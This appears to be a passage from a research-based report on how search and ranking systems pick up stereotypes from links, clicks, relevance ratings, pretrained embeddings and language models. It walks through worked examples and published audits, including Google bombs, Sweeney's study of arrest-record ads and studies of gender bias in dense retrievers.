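### Google's 2007 change

In January 2007 Google introduced an algorithm that it said would reduce the impact of many Google bombs, though it did not claim the algorithm would catch every one. In the announcement, which Techdirt quotes, employees explained that more and more people were mistaking the results for Google's own opinion. They preferred an automatic solution over editing results by hand because it could handle many queries and languages.

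The announcement did not explain how the algorithm recognised a Google bomb. According to an outside account in Search Engine Land's *Google To Implement Googlebomb Fix To Prevent Racist Listings In Google Maps*, the algorithm checks whether the words in a link also appear on the page it points to. If they don't, the page is much less likely to rank for them. Bush's biography fits this account. It stopped ranking for "miserable failure", but briefly ranked for "failure" a few months later, when the page used that word.

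This rule cannot fully explain the results. After the change, readers of *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*, a post by the Google engineer Cutts, noticed that "click here" still led to Adobe, though one of them said that Adobe's page did not contain the phrase. Google may have looked for further signs of coordination. Some readers suspected that it had edited about a hundred famous cases by hand, which would contradict the announcement. Several site owners blamed the change for sudden drops in their rankings, but another reader pointed out that Google had been making other updates for months. Cutts said the change affected only Google bombs and that no false positives had yet come to light.

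The change did not address results like Jew Watch. When a reader raised the "jew" example, Cutts replied that it was technically not a Google bomb, because the site's owner wanted it to appear for that query. A Google bomb, by this definition, pushes up someone else's site. Another reader asked how Google could know this without asking the owner. One rough test would be whether the site itself uses the query words, and Jew Watch had the word in its name. The algorithm was designed to detect links that misdescribed a page, so it would not have flagged a hateful page that its links described accurately.

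### Slurs in Google Maps

In May 2015, during Barack Obama's presidency, people discovered that typing a racial slur followed by "house" into Google Maps brought up the White House. Search Engine Land reported a similar problem with Howard University, a historically Black institution. It also found that slurs against other groups and ordinary profanity led to places, including small record shops.

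In *Sorry for our Google Maps search mess up*, Google vice president Fitzpatrick (2015) explained that Maps used content about places from across the web. The offensive results had typically appeared because people had used the offensive term in online discussions of the place. According to Search Engine Land, Google had begun using such content in a 2014 update called Pigeon. If the owner of a sports shop lists baseball and hockey equipment, and a customer writes in a blog post that the shop is also good for skis, Maps might then return the shop in searches for ski equipment. The customer may not have to link to the shop, because using its name could be enough. The same process associates a slur with a building when people repeatedly mention the two together.

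Search Engine Land found no sign of an organised campaign. If the 2007 change checked the words in links to web pages, it would not have prevented the problem, because Maps was using mentions that did not need to include a link. Fitzpatrick wrote that Google would build on an algorithmic change developed for Search, which Search Engine Land identified as the eight-year-old Google bomb fix. Search Engine Land thought a place would probably stop ranking for a slur that did not appear on its own site or in its listing, and expected Google to draw up a list of words for which no place could rank.

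Google's Search and Maps had a similar weakness, but Google had to extend the protection in Search to Maps. The case shows, on a live product, that fixing one way other people's words influence a ranking can leave another open. It does not show an association surviving its own correction, because nobody had corrected these results in Maps before. Fitzpatrick said the update would roll out gradually and address the majority of such searches, but gave no figures and did not say which searches would remain.

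### Which groups links make visible

Links can also put a group at a disadvantage even when nobody uses hostile language. People tend to link to others like themselves (homophily) and to pages that are already popular. In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) modeled a network that grows through these two habits and measured how PageRank ranked the minority group.

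In the model, the chance that one page links to another is proportional to the number of links the second page already has, multiplied by a homophily value between 0 and 1. Suppose this value is 0.8 for links between majority pages and therefore 0.2 for links from majority pages to minority pages. A majority page will link to one of two candidates, a majority page and a minority page that each have four links. The weights are 0.8 × 4 and 0.2 × 4, so the link goes to the majority candidate 80 percent of the time. Once that candidate has eight links and the minority candidate still has four, the figure rises to about 89 percent.

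The researchers generated networks of 2,000 nodes with a minority of 10 to 50 percent. They compared the minority's share of the top-ranked nodes, at many cutoffs in the ranking, with its share of the whole network. PageRank tended to under-represent minorities when the majority preferred to link to its own group (homophily), represent them roughly in proportion when the majority had no preference, and over-represent them when the majority preferred to link to the minority. With a minority of 10 percent, for example, under-representation appeared when the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and no lower than the minority's. A preference for linking to popular pages concentrated PageRank in a few nodes, but that preference alone did not favour either group.

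A minority that was under-represented in the top 5 percent of the ranking usually remained so until the count was extended to about the top 80 percent. Its members could rise by linking to each other even more strongly than the majority's members did, or by creating more links overall, although Espín-Noboa and colleagues cautioned that these strategies might not work in every setting. When they compared the model with four real networks, the version with both habits best explained the rankings in the two made of hyperlinks, one between political blogs from the 2004 US election and the other between Wikipedia articles about US politicians.

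These results concern the visibility of a group's members, not of stereotyped content about the group. Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier (2022), in *Minorities in networks and algorithms*, define visibility as the attention a group receives compared with what would be expected from its size or intrinsic value, and acknowledge that both standards are debatable. In the "Jew" case, the offending page was about Jews and came from someone hostile to them, so counting how many Jewish authors ranked highly would not have measured the problem. In one of the four real networks, which consists of Twitter users, the minority are users whose posts are hateful, so raising their visibility would spread more stereotypes.

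### Links and the "black girls" results

Nobody appears to have published a study of the links to the pages Noble found for "black girls" in 2011, as Bar-Ilan did for "Jew". Links remain a plausible cause of those results, because pornographic sites could have had high PageRank, many links with the phrase as anchor text, or both. An archive of links from the period could show which was true. If most of the links with that phrase came from a cluster of sites with the same owner, this would support Noble's argument that site owners used money and skill to reach the first page. Links collected today would be much weaker evidence, since sites have closed and publicity about the results has produced new links, as it did for Jew Watch.

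Even a complete archive would not show how much weight Google gave to links, and the network model cannot supply that information either. The model divides people into two groups by a single attribute, which Espín-Noboa and colleagues note cannot capture disadvantages that combine, such as those of race and gender. The 2007 change was already in place when Noble ran the search. If it worked as Search Engine Land described, it would not have affected a pornographic site that used the words "black girls" on its own pages.

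## Tracing an association to searches and clicks

Search companies keep their click records private, so most evidence that a search engine can learn a stereotype from clicks is indirect. It comes from research on how ranking models learn from clicks and from experiments with search users.

### How an early order confirms itself

A search log records each query, the list of results and the ones the user clicked. An engineer can treat each click as a sign that the clicked page should rank above the other candidates for that query, then train a model to rank pages in line with the clicks as closely as possible. The model learns from features of the query and the page, such as how well their words match, so it can apply what it learns to new queries. An association it learns from one identity term may then affect results for another.

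Clicks are a flawed guide to what users want because of position bias, the tendency to click higher results even when lower ones are just as good. Suppose a neutral page and a stereotyped page are equally attractive answers to an identity term, and the engine happens to put the stereotyped one first. Of 100 users, 60 look at the first result and 30 at the second, and half of those who look at a page click it. The stereotyped page gets 30 clicks and the neutral page gets 15. An engine that ranks by clicks will keep this order, and the next 100 users will produce the same counts. After 1,000 searches the totals are 300 and 150, which looks like strong evidence that users prefer the stereotyped page, though they don't. Even if everyone who looked at the neutral page clicked it, it would only tie, with 30 clicks per 100 searches.

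Old clicks can also still count after a correction. Suppose this engine adds up raw clicks over 13 months, the period Google's Navboost covers, and an engineer introduces a re-ranking rule that puts the neutral page first. The neutral page now gets 30 clicks per 100 searches and the stereotyped page gets 15, but the earlier clicks count until they expire. If the number of searches is steady, the two pages' totals become equal only after six and a half months. If the engineer removed the rule before then, the stereotyped page would rank first again.

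### Adjusting for position

The usual remedy is to divide each page's clicks by the chance that a user saw the page. In the example, 30 / 0.6 and 15 / 0.3 both equal 50, so the false preference disappears. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) proves that weighting clicks this way gives, on average, the same estimate of a ranking's quality as knowing how relevant every page was to each user. The proof assumes that the chances are correct and that every relevant page has some chance of being seen.

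A search engine can't observe which results users look at, but it can estimate by experiment how likely they are to look at each position. For a small share of searches, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with one from a random lower position, then compared how often users clicked the same page in each place. If a page gets 30 clicks in first place and 15 in second, second place receives half as much attention, and the method needs only that ratio.

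In simulations based on queries with human relevance ratings, a model that ignored position bias barely improved with more clicks, while the model that adjusted for it came close to the quality of one trained on the full ratings. The researchers then trained both models on 21 days of clicks from a live search engine for scientific articles and mixed their results into shared lists to see which model's results users preferred. The adjusted model won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is good evidence that the method works on a real engine, though nobody checked how it affected identity terms.

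The right size of the adjustment is uncertain. One common formula, which appears in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020), sets the chance of being seen to 1 divided by the rank, raised to a power that reflects how quickly attention falls. With a power of 1, a click in tenth place counts ten times as much as a click in first. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) instead used a weight of 2.51 for tenth place, based on click rates in real search logs. An earlier attempt in the same study to learn the chances along with the ranking gave estimates that did not fall with rank as expected. The paper suggests that the logs may also have contained invalid clicks, malicious activity and effects of how the results were presented.

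Users may also click the first result because they trust the engine's judgement. If 60 of 100 users see the stereotyped page and trust raises the share of them who click it from 50 to 60 percent, the page gets 36 clicks. Dividing by 0.6, the share of users who saw it, gives 60, compared with 50 for the neutral page, so part of the false preference remains. If a neutral page ranks so low that nobody sees it, it has no clicks to adjust.

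### Real preferences

Position adjustment is meant to recover what users want, so it will preserve a real preference for stereotyped results. If 60 percent of the people who look at the stereotyped page click it, compared with 40 percent for the neutral page, the adjusted counts will favor the stereotyped page 60 to 40 whichever page comes first. The stereotyped page will rank higher even though the adjustment worked correctly. The preference need not be widespread, because a click log counts searches instead of people. Someone who searches for an identity term every day has far more influence than someone who does so once a year.

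What people want from one query might also affect the results for another. The Advocate's *Google Tweak Stops 'Lesbian' Searches From Returning So Much Porn* (2019) suggested that frequent searches for "lesbian porn" had led Google to associate "lesbian" with pornography, even if most people who typed the single word wanted something else. This is plausible for a system that learns from search logs, but the explanation was the magazine's, not Google's. The efforts of site owners could also explain the results, as with "black girls".

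### Stereotypes in queries

The wording of a query can skew the clicks before anyone sees a result. In *Show me a "Male Nurse"!*, Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues (2023) studied gender bias in how people phrase queries. In *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation*, Raj, Mitra and colleagues (2023) examined searches that add a gender to an earlier query. Someone might add a gender because the first page of results showed only one, or because they expected it to.

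Suppose 100 people want pictures of nurses, and 40 of them want pictures of men. If 30 of those 40 type "male nurse" and everyone else types "nurse", the plain query comes from 60 people who want women and 10 who want men. A model trained on their clicks will learn a ratio of six women to one man, although the ratio among all 100 people was three to two. Adjusting for the position of each result on the page would not correct this, because the clicks accurately reflect what the people who typed "nurse" wanted. The size of the effect on a real engine would depend on how often people add the gender.

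### Stereotypes in relevance judgements

Search engines also learn from the scores of paid raters, as Google's RankEmbed does. If raters consider a page more relevant when it fits a stereotype, the engine will learn the stereotype from their scores. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) tested whether raters do this in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* They chose six queries stereotypically linked to one gender, such as "how to become ceo" and "how to easily clean at home". For each query, they showed a female and a male version of one relevant and one irrelevant document. In the cleaning document, for example, "housewife" became "houseman". Fifty crowdworkers rated each version's relevance from 0 to 3.

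For the relevant documents, the version that matched the stereotype scored higher in five of the six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was for cleaning, where the female version averaged 2.10 and the male version 1.76 (p = 0.053). For the irrelevant documents, the stereotyped version scored higher in only three cases. The only significant result went against the stereotype. For the query "what is considered plus size", raters gave a page about underweight men 1.00 and the same page about underweight women 0.70 (p = 0.048). Krieg and colleagues thought this might be because the page's wording presented being underweight as surprising, which may have seemed more apt for men.

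If there were no real effects, 12 comparisons would still have roughly a 46 percent chance of producing at least one result this strong, assuming the comparisons were independent. The paper concludes that biased content influences relevance judgements, especially in categories associated with women, but its discussion is rightly more cautious and describes only a possible tendency. A smaller test with ten women and ten men found no sign that the rater's gender mattered, but it had too few raters to rule out an effect.

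These findings are compatible with those of Kay's team, whose participants preferred image results that matched an occupation's stereotype. Kay's participants judged sets of pictures, where gender is easy to see, while Krieg's judged one text at a time. Neither study recorded clicks on a ranked list, the data a search engine would learn from.

### Arrest-record advertisements

The best-known case that people attribute to clicks involves advertisements, which Google ranks separately from ordinary results. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) examined ads for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some of the ads were neutral, while others suggested that the person being searched for had an arrest record, with headlines such as "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?"

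Sweeney used first names as a proxy for race, choosing 63 that earlier research had linked to Black or white babies or that image searches suggested were linked to one race. Sweeney then found 2,184 full names of real people online with those first names. Where a photograph was available, it showed a Black person for 88 percent of the Black-associated names and a white person for 96 percent of the white-associated names. In September and October 2012, Sweeney searched for each full name on Google and on the Reuters news site, which showed ads supplied by Google, and cleared the browser's history each time.

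| Site | First name associated with | Full names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black people | 835 | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters | White people | 1,349 | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black people | 835 | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White people | 1,349 | 66 | 53 (80%) |

The difference in wording was statistically significant on both sites. The exceptions included "Dustin", a white-associated name that drew arrest ads in 81 percent of cases on Reuters, and "Imani", a Black-associated name that drew neutral ads in 75 percent. Arrest records did not explain the examples Sweeney checked. A search for Latanya Sweeney showed an arrest ad although she had no record, while a search for Jill Foley showed a neutral ad although the company's database listed an arrest record under that name.

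The cause is much less certain. An advertiser can give Google several texts for the same search, and over time Google favors the one that gets the most clicks. If users clicked arrest ads more often after searching for Black-associated names, Google would show those ads more often for such names. But Sweeney had no click data to test this. She also considered whether Instant Checkmate had supplied more arrest texts for those names, or whether Google's method of storing ads for quick delivery had affected which ads appeared. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name.

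In the table, the two groups of names differ more in how often ads appeared than in how the ads were worded. On Google, Instant Checkmate ads appeared about 44 times per 100 Black-associated names and 5 times per 100 white-associated names. Competition between texts affects the wording of an ad once it appears, so it does not by itself explain why ads appeared so much more often for Black-associated names.

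### Too few clicks

A shortage of clicks can also produce a gap. For *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) ran the same Google ad, for federal government jobs, on searches for 865 full names, using nearly all of Sweeney's first names. After six weeks in 2019, Google still considered the ad eligible to appear for 22 percent of the Black-associated names and 11 percent of the white-associated ones, although users had clicked it at almost the same rate for both groups (0.53 and 0.56 percent).

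The reason appears to be that people searched for the Black-associated names less often. Google had shown the ad an average of 13 times for each of these names and 88 times for each white-associated name. Google needs to show an ad some number of times before it can score the ad's quality. It had scored this ad in 74 percent of the campaigns for Black-associated names and 95 percent of those for white-associated names, and the score was always low. When the researchers accounted for search volume, the gap in eligibility shrank from 11 percentage points to about 5 and was no longer statistically significant.

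Lambrecht and Tucker illustrate the effect with groups of 300 and 3,000 people. If a system needs 100 observations to reject a bad ad, a third of the smaller group will see it, compared with about 3 percent of the larger group. A useful ad that gets few clicks would also keep running longer for the smaller group. In a second experiment, an ad about employment rights became ineligible within a day for searches about discrimination against Jews and Muslims, after 18 and 20 showings, but remained eligible for most of the less-searched religions.

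This mechanism could have contributed to Sweeney's result if the arrest texts were unpopular and Google was slower to drop them for rarer names. If the texts were popular with everyone, Google would have learned sooner to favour them for common names, which were more often white-associated. Lambrecht and Tucker did not rule out other causes, such as the advertiser's own policies. Ad prices can also affect who sees an ad. *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), an earlier field test by the same researchers, found that fewer women than men saw a gender-neutral ad for science and technology careers because showing ads to younger women cost more.

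### From social inequality to search results

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) proposed a wider loop in which an unequal society produces biased search results, which lead users to decisions that preserve the inequality. They tested the first part by searching Google Images for "person" in the main language of each country, in 37 countries in August 2021 and in 52 countries three months later. They then compared the share of men in the top 100 images with an index of gender inequality covering work, education, health and politics.

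The images from more unequal countries tended to show more men. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation between countries. In Hungary and Turkey, about 90 percent of the images showed men, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland. The pattern could arise without clicks, because websites in more unequal countries may publish more pictures of men. Countries that share a language also share many websites, so they are not fully independent cases.

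For the second part, 130 Americans saw mock image results for four unfamiliar occupations, such as "peruker" (a wigmaker) and "lapidary" (a gem cutter). Some pages showed 90 percent men and others showed equal numbers of men and women. Participants thought a woman was the more likely worker in 31 percent of cases after seeing the male-dominated pages and 58 percent after seeing the balanced ones. When choosing between a male and a female applicant, they chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after a balanced page.

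This effect is much larger than the one Kay's team found, probably because the participants knew almost nothing about these occupations. It shows that a ranking can shape a first impression, but it is weaker evidence about "nurse" or "CEO", for which people already have firm expectations.

Vlasceanu and Amodio did not measure whether people who had seen male-dominated results went on to click more pictures of men, or whether Google then ranked those pictures higher, so their work does not test the part of the loop that would lead back to the search engine. A search company could test this by showing balanced results for an identity term to a random group of users, training one ranking model on their clicks and another on everyone else's, and comparing the two models' results.

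## Tracing an association to training text and pretrained models

Before a modern ranking model learns from clicks or human ratings, it has usually learned from a much larger body of general text, or it uses embeddings trained on such text. Engineers call this stage pretraining. Encyclopedias, newspapers and websites can therefore affect the results for an identity term even if nobody has searched for it.

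### How words come to have similar embeddings

Word2Vec, the first widely used method for producing embeddings, starts by giving every word a random list of numbers. It then goes through a large collection of text, a few words at a time, and adjusts the numbers so that each word's embedding better predicts the words nearby. Words that appear in similar surroundings receive similar adjustments, so their embeddings end up close together. "Nurse" and "woman" may rarely appear side by side, but if both often appear near "her", their embeddings will move closer.

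In a small example, raw counts can stand in for the learned numbers. Suppose the words below appear near "hospital", "her" and "his" this many thousand times in a collection of text:

| Word | Near "hospital" | Near "her" | Near "his" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| surgeon | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| woman | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| man | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| patient | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Each row serves as an embedding of three numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds.

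Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 3 for "nurse" and 9 for "woman". Their similarity is (2 × 1 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 4) / (3 × 9), or 0.81, while "nurse" and "man" have a similarity of 0.67. "Surgeon" has a similarity of 0.67 with "woman" and 0.81 with "man". Dividing by length keeps common words from scoring highly just because their counts are large.

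### How similarity raises a document's score

The simplest embedding-based system that Fabris and colleagues tested averages the embeddings of the words in the query, does the same for each document, and ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query. Suppose someone searches for "nurse", and two documents consist of the words "woman patient" and "man patient". The word-matching formula BM25 gives both a score of zero because neither contains "nurse". But if their average embeddings have similarities of 0.97 and 0.89 to the query, the embedding-based system ranks the document about a woman first, although the user did not mention gender. In a search for "surgeon", it would rank the document about a man first.

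The same calculation makes embeddings useful. "Patient" has a similarity of 0.96 to "nurse", so the system can find documents about patients for someone who typed only "nurse". The calculation can't be used to tell this helpful link from the stereotyped one.

Current systems that search by meaning, such as Google's RankEmbed, are called dense retrievers. They use a neural network to embed each text as a whole instead of averaging fixed word embeddings. Each word's contribution depends on its context, so "labor" need not suggest childbirth in a search for "child labor".

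### The word-embedding association test

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted a psychological test to measure associations in embeddings. The original test infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. Their version, the word-embedding association test, compares two groups of target words, such as occupations, with two groups of attribute words, such as female and male terms. A target word's score is its average cosine similarity to the female terms minus its average similarity to the male terms. In the example above, "nurse" scores 0.15 and "surgeon" −0.15.

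Suppose "midwife" scores 0.25 and "electrician" −0.05. "Nurse" and "midwife" then average 0.20, and "surgeon" and "electrician" average −0.10, a difference of 0.30. Dividing by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.158, gives an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester regroups the words in every possible way. Four words, fewer than real tests use, can form two pairs in six ways, counting which pair comes first. Only the original grouping gives a difference this large, so p is 1/6.

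As Fabris's team recounts, the 2017 work found that embeddings reproduced the stereotypes known from the psychological test, including links between men and careers and between women and family. It showed that a program could learn such associations from ordinary text alone. The embedding version of the test has since become less useful for search. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, decided against using it to audit hiring models because it suits fixed word embeddings and short word lists, while those models encode whole documents. A high score also doesn't show that the association changes a ranking, since a ranker might give it little weight.

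### Neural rankers and word matching

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, measured gender bias in the rankings themselves. They used MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million passages with queries from Bing's logs, to compare BM25 with six neural rankers that reordered BM25's results. Two of the rankers, BERT-Base and BERT-Large, were built on a language model pretrained on general text. The other four were older designs that started from pretrained GloVe word embeddings.

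To find queries, they ran all seven systems and took from each the 500 queries with the most male-leaning results and the 500 with the most female-leaning. Removing duplicates left 3,924. Three crowdworkers then judged whether each query referred to a gender, as "earliest pregnancy symptoms" does. By majority vote, 1,765 did not, including "what is the meaning of resurrect".

Rekabsaz and Schedl counted gendered content with lists of 32 female and 32 male words. In the simpler of their two measures, a passage counts as male if it contains any word from the male list and as female if it contains any from the female list, and it can count as both. The figures below show how many more passages per 100 contained a male word than a female word:

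| Ranker | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| KNRM | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| MatchPyramid | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| PACRR | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| ConvKNRM | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| BERT-Large | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| BERT-Base | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

Every system leaned towards men, and the BERT rankers leaned furthest by this measure. The other measure took into account how often each word occurred, and both measures also had versions that gave more weight to the top of the list. In 92 of the 96 comparisons, a neural ranker leaned more towards men than BM25 did. The comparisons overlap heavily, so they are far from 96 independent pieces of evidence. The differences are also small. BERT-Base added roughly one male-leaning passage to the top ten for every six queries.

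The researchers picked the queries with the most lopsided results, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary searches. They also had no baseline for how many male words a good set of results should contain. BERT-Base ranked relevant passages much higher than BM25 did, and if relevant passages mention men more often, a better ranker's results will too, even if it hasn't learned a stereotype.

The measure is also a poor test for particular stereotypes, since a ranker that returned men for "CEO" and women for "nurse" could score zero. The study is evidence of a general lean towards men, which is related to but distinct from a stereotyped association.

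### Why studies disagree about newer rankers

Later work had mixed results on whether neural rankers increase gender bias. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) drew 20 queries at random from the same 1,765 and had crowdworkers label whole passages as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. In the top ten, the gap between the attention going to male-biased and female-biased passages was 3.5 percentage points for BM25 and 0.9 for a BERT ranker, the opposite of the 2020 result. The gap for MiniLM, a smaller neural ranker, was 3.4.

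| Study | Queries | Measure | Neural rankers compared with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekabsaz and Schedl | 1,765, from a pool with lopsided results | Male words minus female words | Leaned further towards men |
| Fabris and colleagues | 249 on news topics | Whether the text leans the same way as the query | One slightly lower, one somewhat higher |
| Mousavian and colleagues | 20 from the 2020 set | Human labels for whole passages | Smaller gap or no difference |

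Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. A word count treats "his mother" as one male and one female word, while a person may see a passage about a boy. In 22 percent of cases in Mousavian's data, labels based on word counts differed from people's judgments of whether a passage was neutral. The BERT models were also different versions. The 2025 result is better measured but much less certain, because it rests on 20 queries with ten results each. The gap between BM25 and BERT is about five passages out of 200, and a different set of queries could easily reverse it.

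Fabris's team used GSR, which ignores a lean toward one gender that is the same for every query. Both of their neural rankers took Word2Vec embeddings as input, but their GSR scores were well below that of the system that averaged the embeddings. The researchers attribute this to training on relevance, which led the rankers to give less weight to the part of the embeddings that carries gender. A ranker can therefore have a stereotype in its embeddings without passing much of it on to its rankings.

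### Separating pretraining from ranking data

A pretrained model can bring in associations that the ranking data lack because it was trained on far more text. Ranking data might contain no query with the word "lesbienne", but a model pretrained on French websites will already have an embedding for it that sits close to those of certain other words. Training on the ranking data may never correct that embedding, since no query contains the word. How much each source contributes also depends on the model's design. In KNRM, one of the rankers from 2020, word embeddings make up all but 11 of about 109 million parameters.

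A tester can separate the sources by swapping one while keeping the other fixed. Suppose someone creates a second version of the pretraining text and of the ranking data, exchanging "he" with "she", "man" with "woman" and so on throughout. Any gender association a model learns from the altered version should point the other way. The tester trains four rankers and measures how many more results per 100 mention men than women in the same unaltered collection:

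| Pretraining text | Original ranking data | Swapped ranking data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 |
| Swapped | 2 | 0 |

Swapping the pretraining text lowers the figure by 4 in both columns because pretraining's contribution changes from +2 to −2. Pretraining therefore contributes 2 of the original 6. By the same reasoning, the ranking data contribute 1. The remaining 3 come from elsewhere, most obviously the documents in the collection. If the drop had differed between the columns, the two sources would have been interacting, and the figure could not be divided so simply.

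Pretraining a large model twice is expensive. A cheaper test uses existing pretrained models, but these also differ in size and quality, so the tester would need several of each kind. Rekabsaz and Schedl carried out part of such a test. They retrained the four older rankers on the same ranking data, starting from random numbers instead of GloVe embeddings. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the versions with pretrained embeddings leaned at least as far towards men. In MatchPyramid's top ten, the figure was 4.7 with GloVe and 4.0 without, close to BM25's 3.9, which suggests that pretraining caused most of the increase. PACRR's figure was instead lower with GloVe (4.3) than without it (4.5). They did not train a BERT ranker from random numbers, so their study does not show how much of BERT's lean came from pretraining.

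The training method may also matter. Yadav compared versions of E5, a family of multilingual embedding models, on 99,000 biographies from 28 professions, measuring the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within a profession. A lower score means the model separates the genders more. The base model scored 0.776. A version trained to tell relevant pairs from irrelevant ones scored 0.764, which was not a statistically significant change, but a version trained to imitate another model's outputs (knowledge distillation) scored 0.599.

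This apparently large effect of method may only reflect a change in how the second model spreads out all its embeddings. When Yadav adjusted for that, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. A separate test with stereotyped sentences showed more bias after distillation in some categories, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Yadav also found that treating every pair of biographies as an independent observation, a common shortcut, gave a p-value near zero for a difference of just 0.0046. This shortcut greatly overstates the amount of evidence, because each biography appears in thousands of pairs.

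### Where the signal travels inside a retriever

Researchers can also look for the association inside a finished model. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied five dense retrievers using 118 queries and male, female and neutral versions of documents. They ran a model on two versions of a document, copied an internal value from one run into the other, and checked how much the document's score changed.

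The gender signal was already present in the embeddings that enter the network. This was almost inevitable, because the paired documents differed in a single word, and replacing that word's embedding at the start turns one document into the other. The result also doesn't show whether the signal came from pretraining or ranking data, since both can affect a finished model's embeddings.

In the last layers of most of the models, a few attention heads (components that move information between words) accounted for much of the difference in scores. These heads also matched words in the document with words in the query. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with an average, most score gaps between versions shrank. The largest gaps involving neutral documents did not, apparently because the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?". Disabling these heads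 to remove the gender signal would probably also make the retriever worse at finding relevant documents.

### Dense retrievers in hiring

Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) audited candidate search in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. They used a language model to write 4,019 freelancer profiles in five languages, along with 669 "twins" that differed only in grammatical gender. They then ranked each twin and its original against the same competitors for 200 project descriptions, using 11 embedding models.

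In English, where the twins differed by a few pronouns, the average shift was less than half a place for every model. Dutch showed practically no shift. The shifts were large in French, Spanish and German, which mark gender in job titles and adjectives. The table gives figures for six of the models. Overlap is the share of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did. Direction ranges from −1, when every shift favours the masculine version, to 1, when every shift favours the feminine one.

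| Model | Average shift in English | Average shift in French | Overlap in French | Direction in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 base | 0.41 | 525 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| E5 large | 0.05 | 431 | 0.14 | −0.96 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.01 | 198 | 0.42 | −0.82 |
| BGE-m3 | 0.17 | 152 | 0.59 | −0.36 |
| Arctic Embed v2 large | 0.04 | 114 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.46 | 106 | 0.83 | −0.22 |

Most of the movement was far below the results a recruiter would read, but the overlap figures show that it also reached the top ten. With E5 base, a French freelancer whose profile made the top ten in one grammatical gender usually missed it in the other. Arctic Embed v2 large, the best of the 11 models at finding suitable candidates, showed little preference for either gender, so a model did not need to favor masculine profiles to be accurate. Changing the grammatical gender still moved profiles in its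 rankings by more than 100 places on average.

The audit shows that grammatical gender alone can change a ranking. It is weaker evidence of stereotyping, because a project description written in the masculine would match a masculine profile more closely on wording alone. Comparing the masculine advantage in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations would help separate the two explanations. The good English scores also do not cover the effect of names, because the twins did not differ in name. Jouanneau's team cites an earlier audit of English résumés that found significant disparities when researchers varied names associated with race and gender.

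### Large language models as rankers

A search system can also have a large language model rank a set of candidates for a query. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests for language models, noted a lack of studies on whether such rankings are fair. It summarises one by Wang and co-authors, who used data from the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a shared benchmark. Language models and older neural rankers both favoured queries associated with women and with Europe. One exception was Mistral-7B, which markedly favoured items associated with men when it compared pairs of relevant items.

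These results suggest a different conclusion from the 2020 study, but they measure something else. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) explains that the benchmark's main fairness score compares the exposure each group receives with a target based partly on world population and partly on the relevant articles. A ranker could match that target while choosing stereotyped articles about every group.

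*A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another test, which changes the user's gender or other attributes in the prompt and checks whether the ranking stays the same. This would reveal a model that recommends different jobs to women and men, but not one that shows everybody the same stereotyped results for "nurse".

### AI-written answers

Many search products now have a language model write an answer from retrieved documents, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. A stereotype can come from the documents, the retriever that selects them or the language model. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured the gender bias of each separately, using 145 questions that could be correctly answered by naming either a man or a woman, such as one about a famous athlete who broke multiple records. A score of −1 means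 every answer named a man, and 1 means every answer named a woman.

Without retrieval, six language models scored between −0.51 and −0.67. The documents that the retriever ranked first scored −0.25. The complete systems scored between −0.51 and −0.66, almost the same as the language models alone. Llama 3.1 8B changed the most, from −0.52 to −0.62, equivalent to about seven of the 145 answers changing from a woman to a man. Famous people are not evenly split by gender, so how far a score is from neutral depends partly on the baseline chosen.

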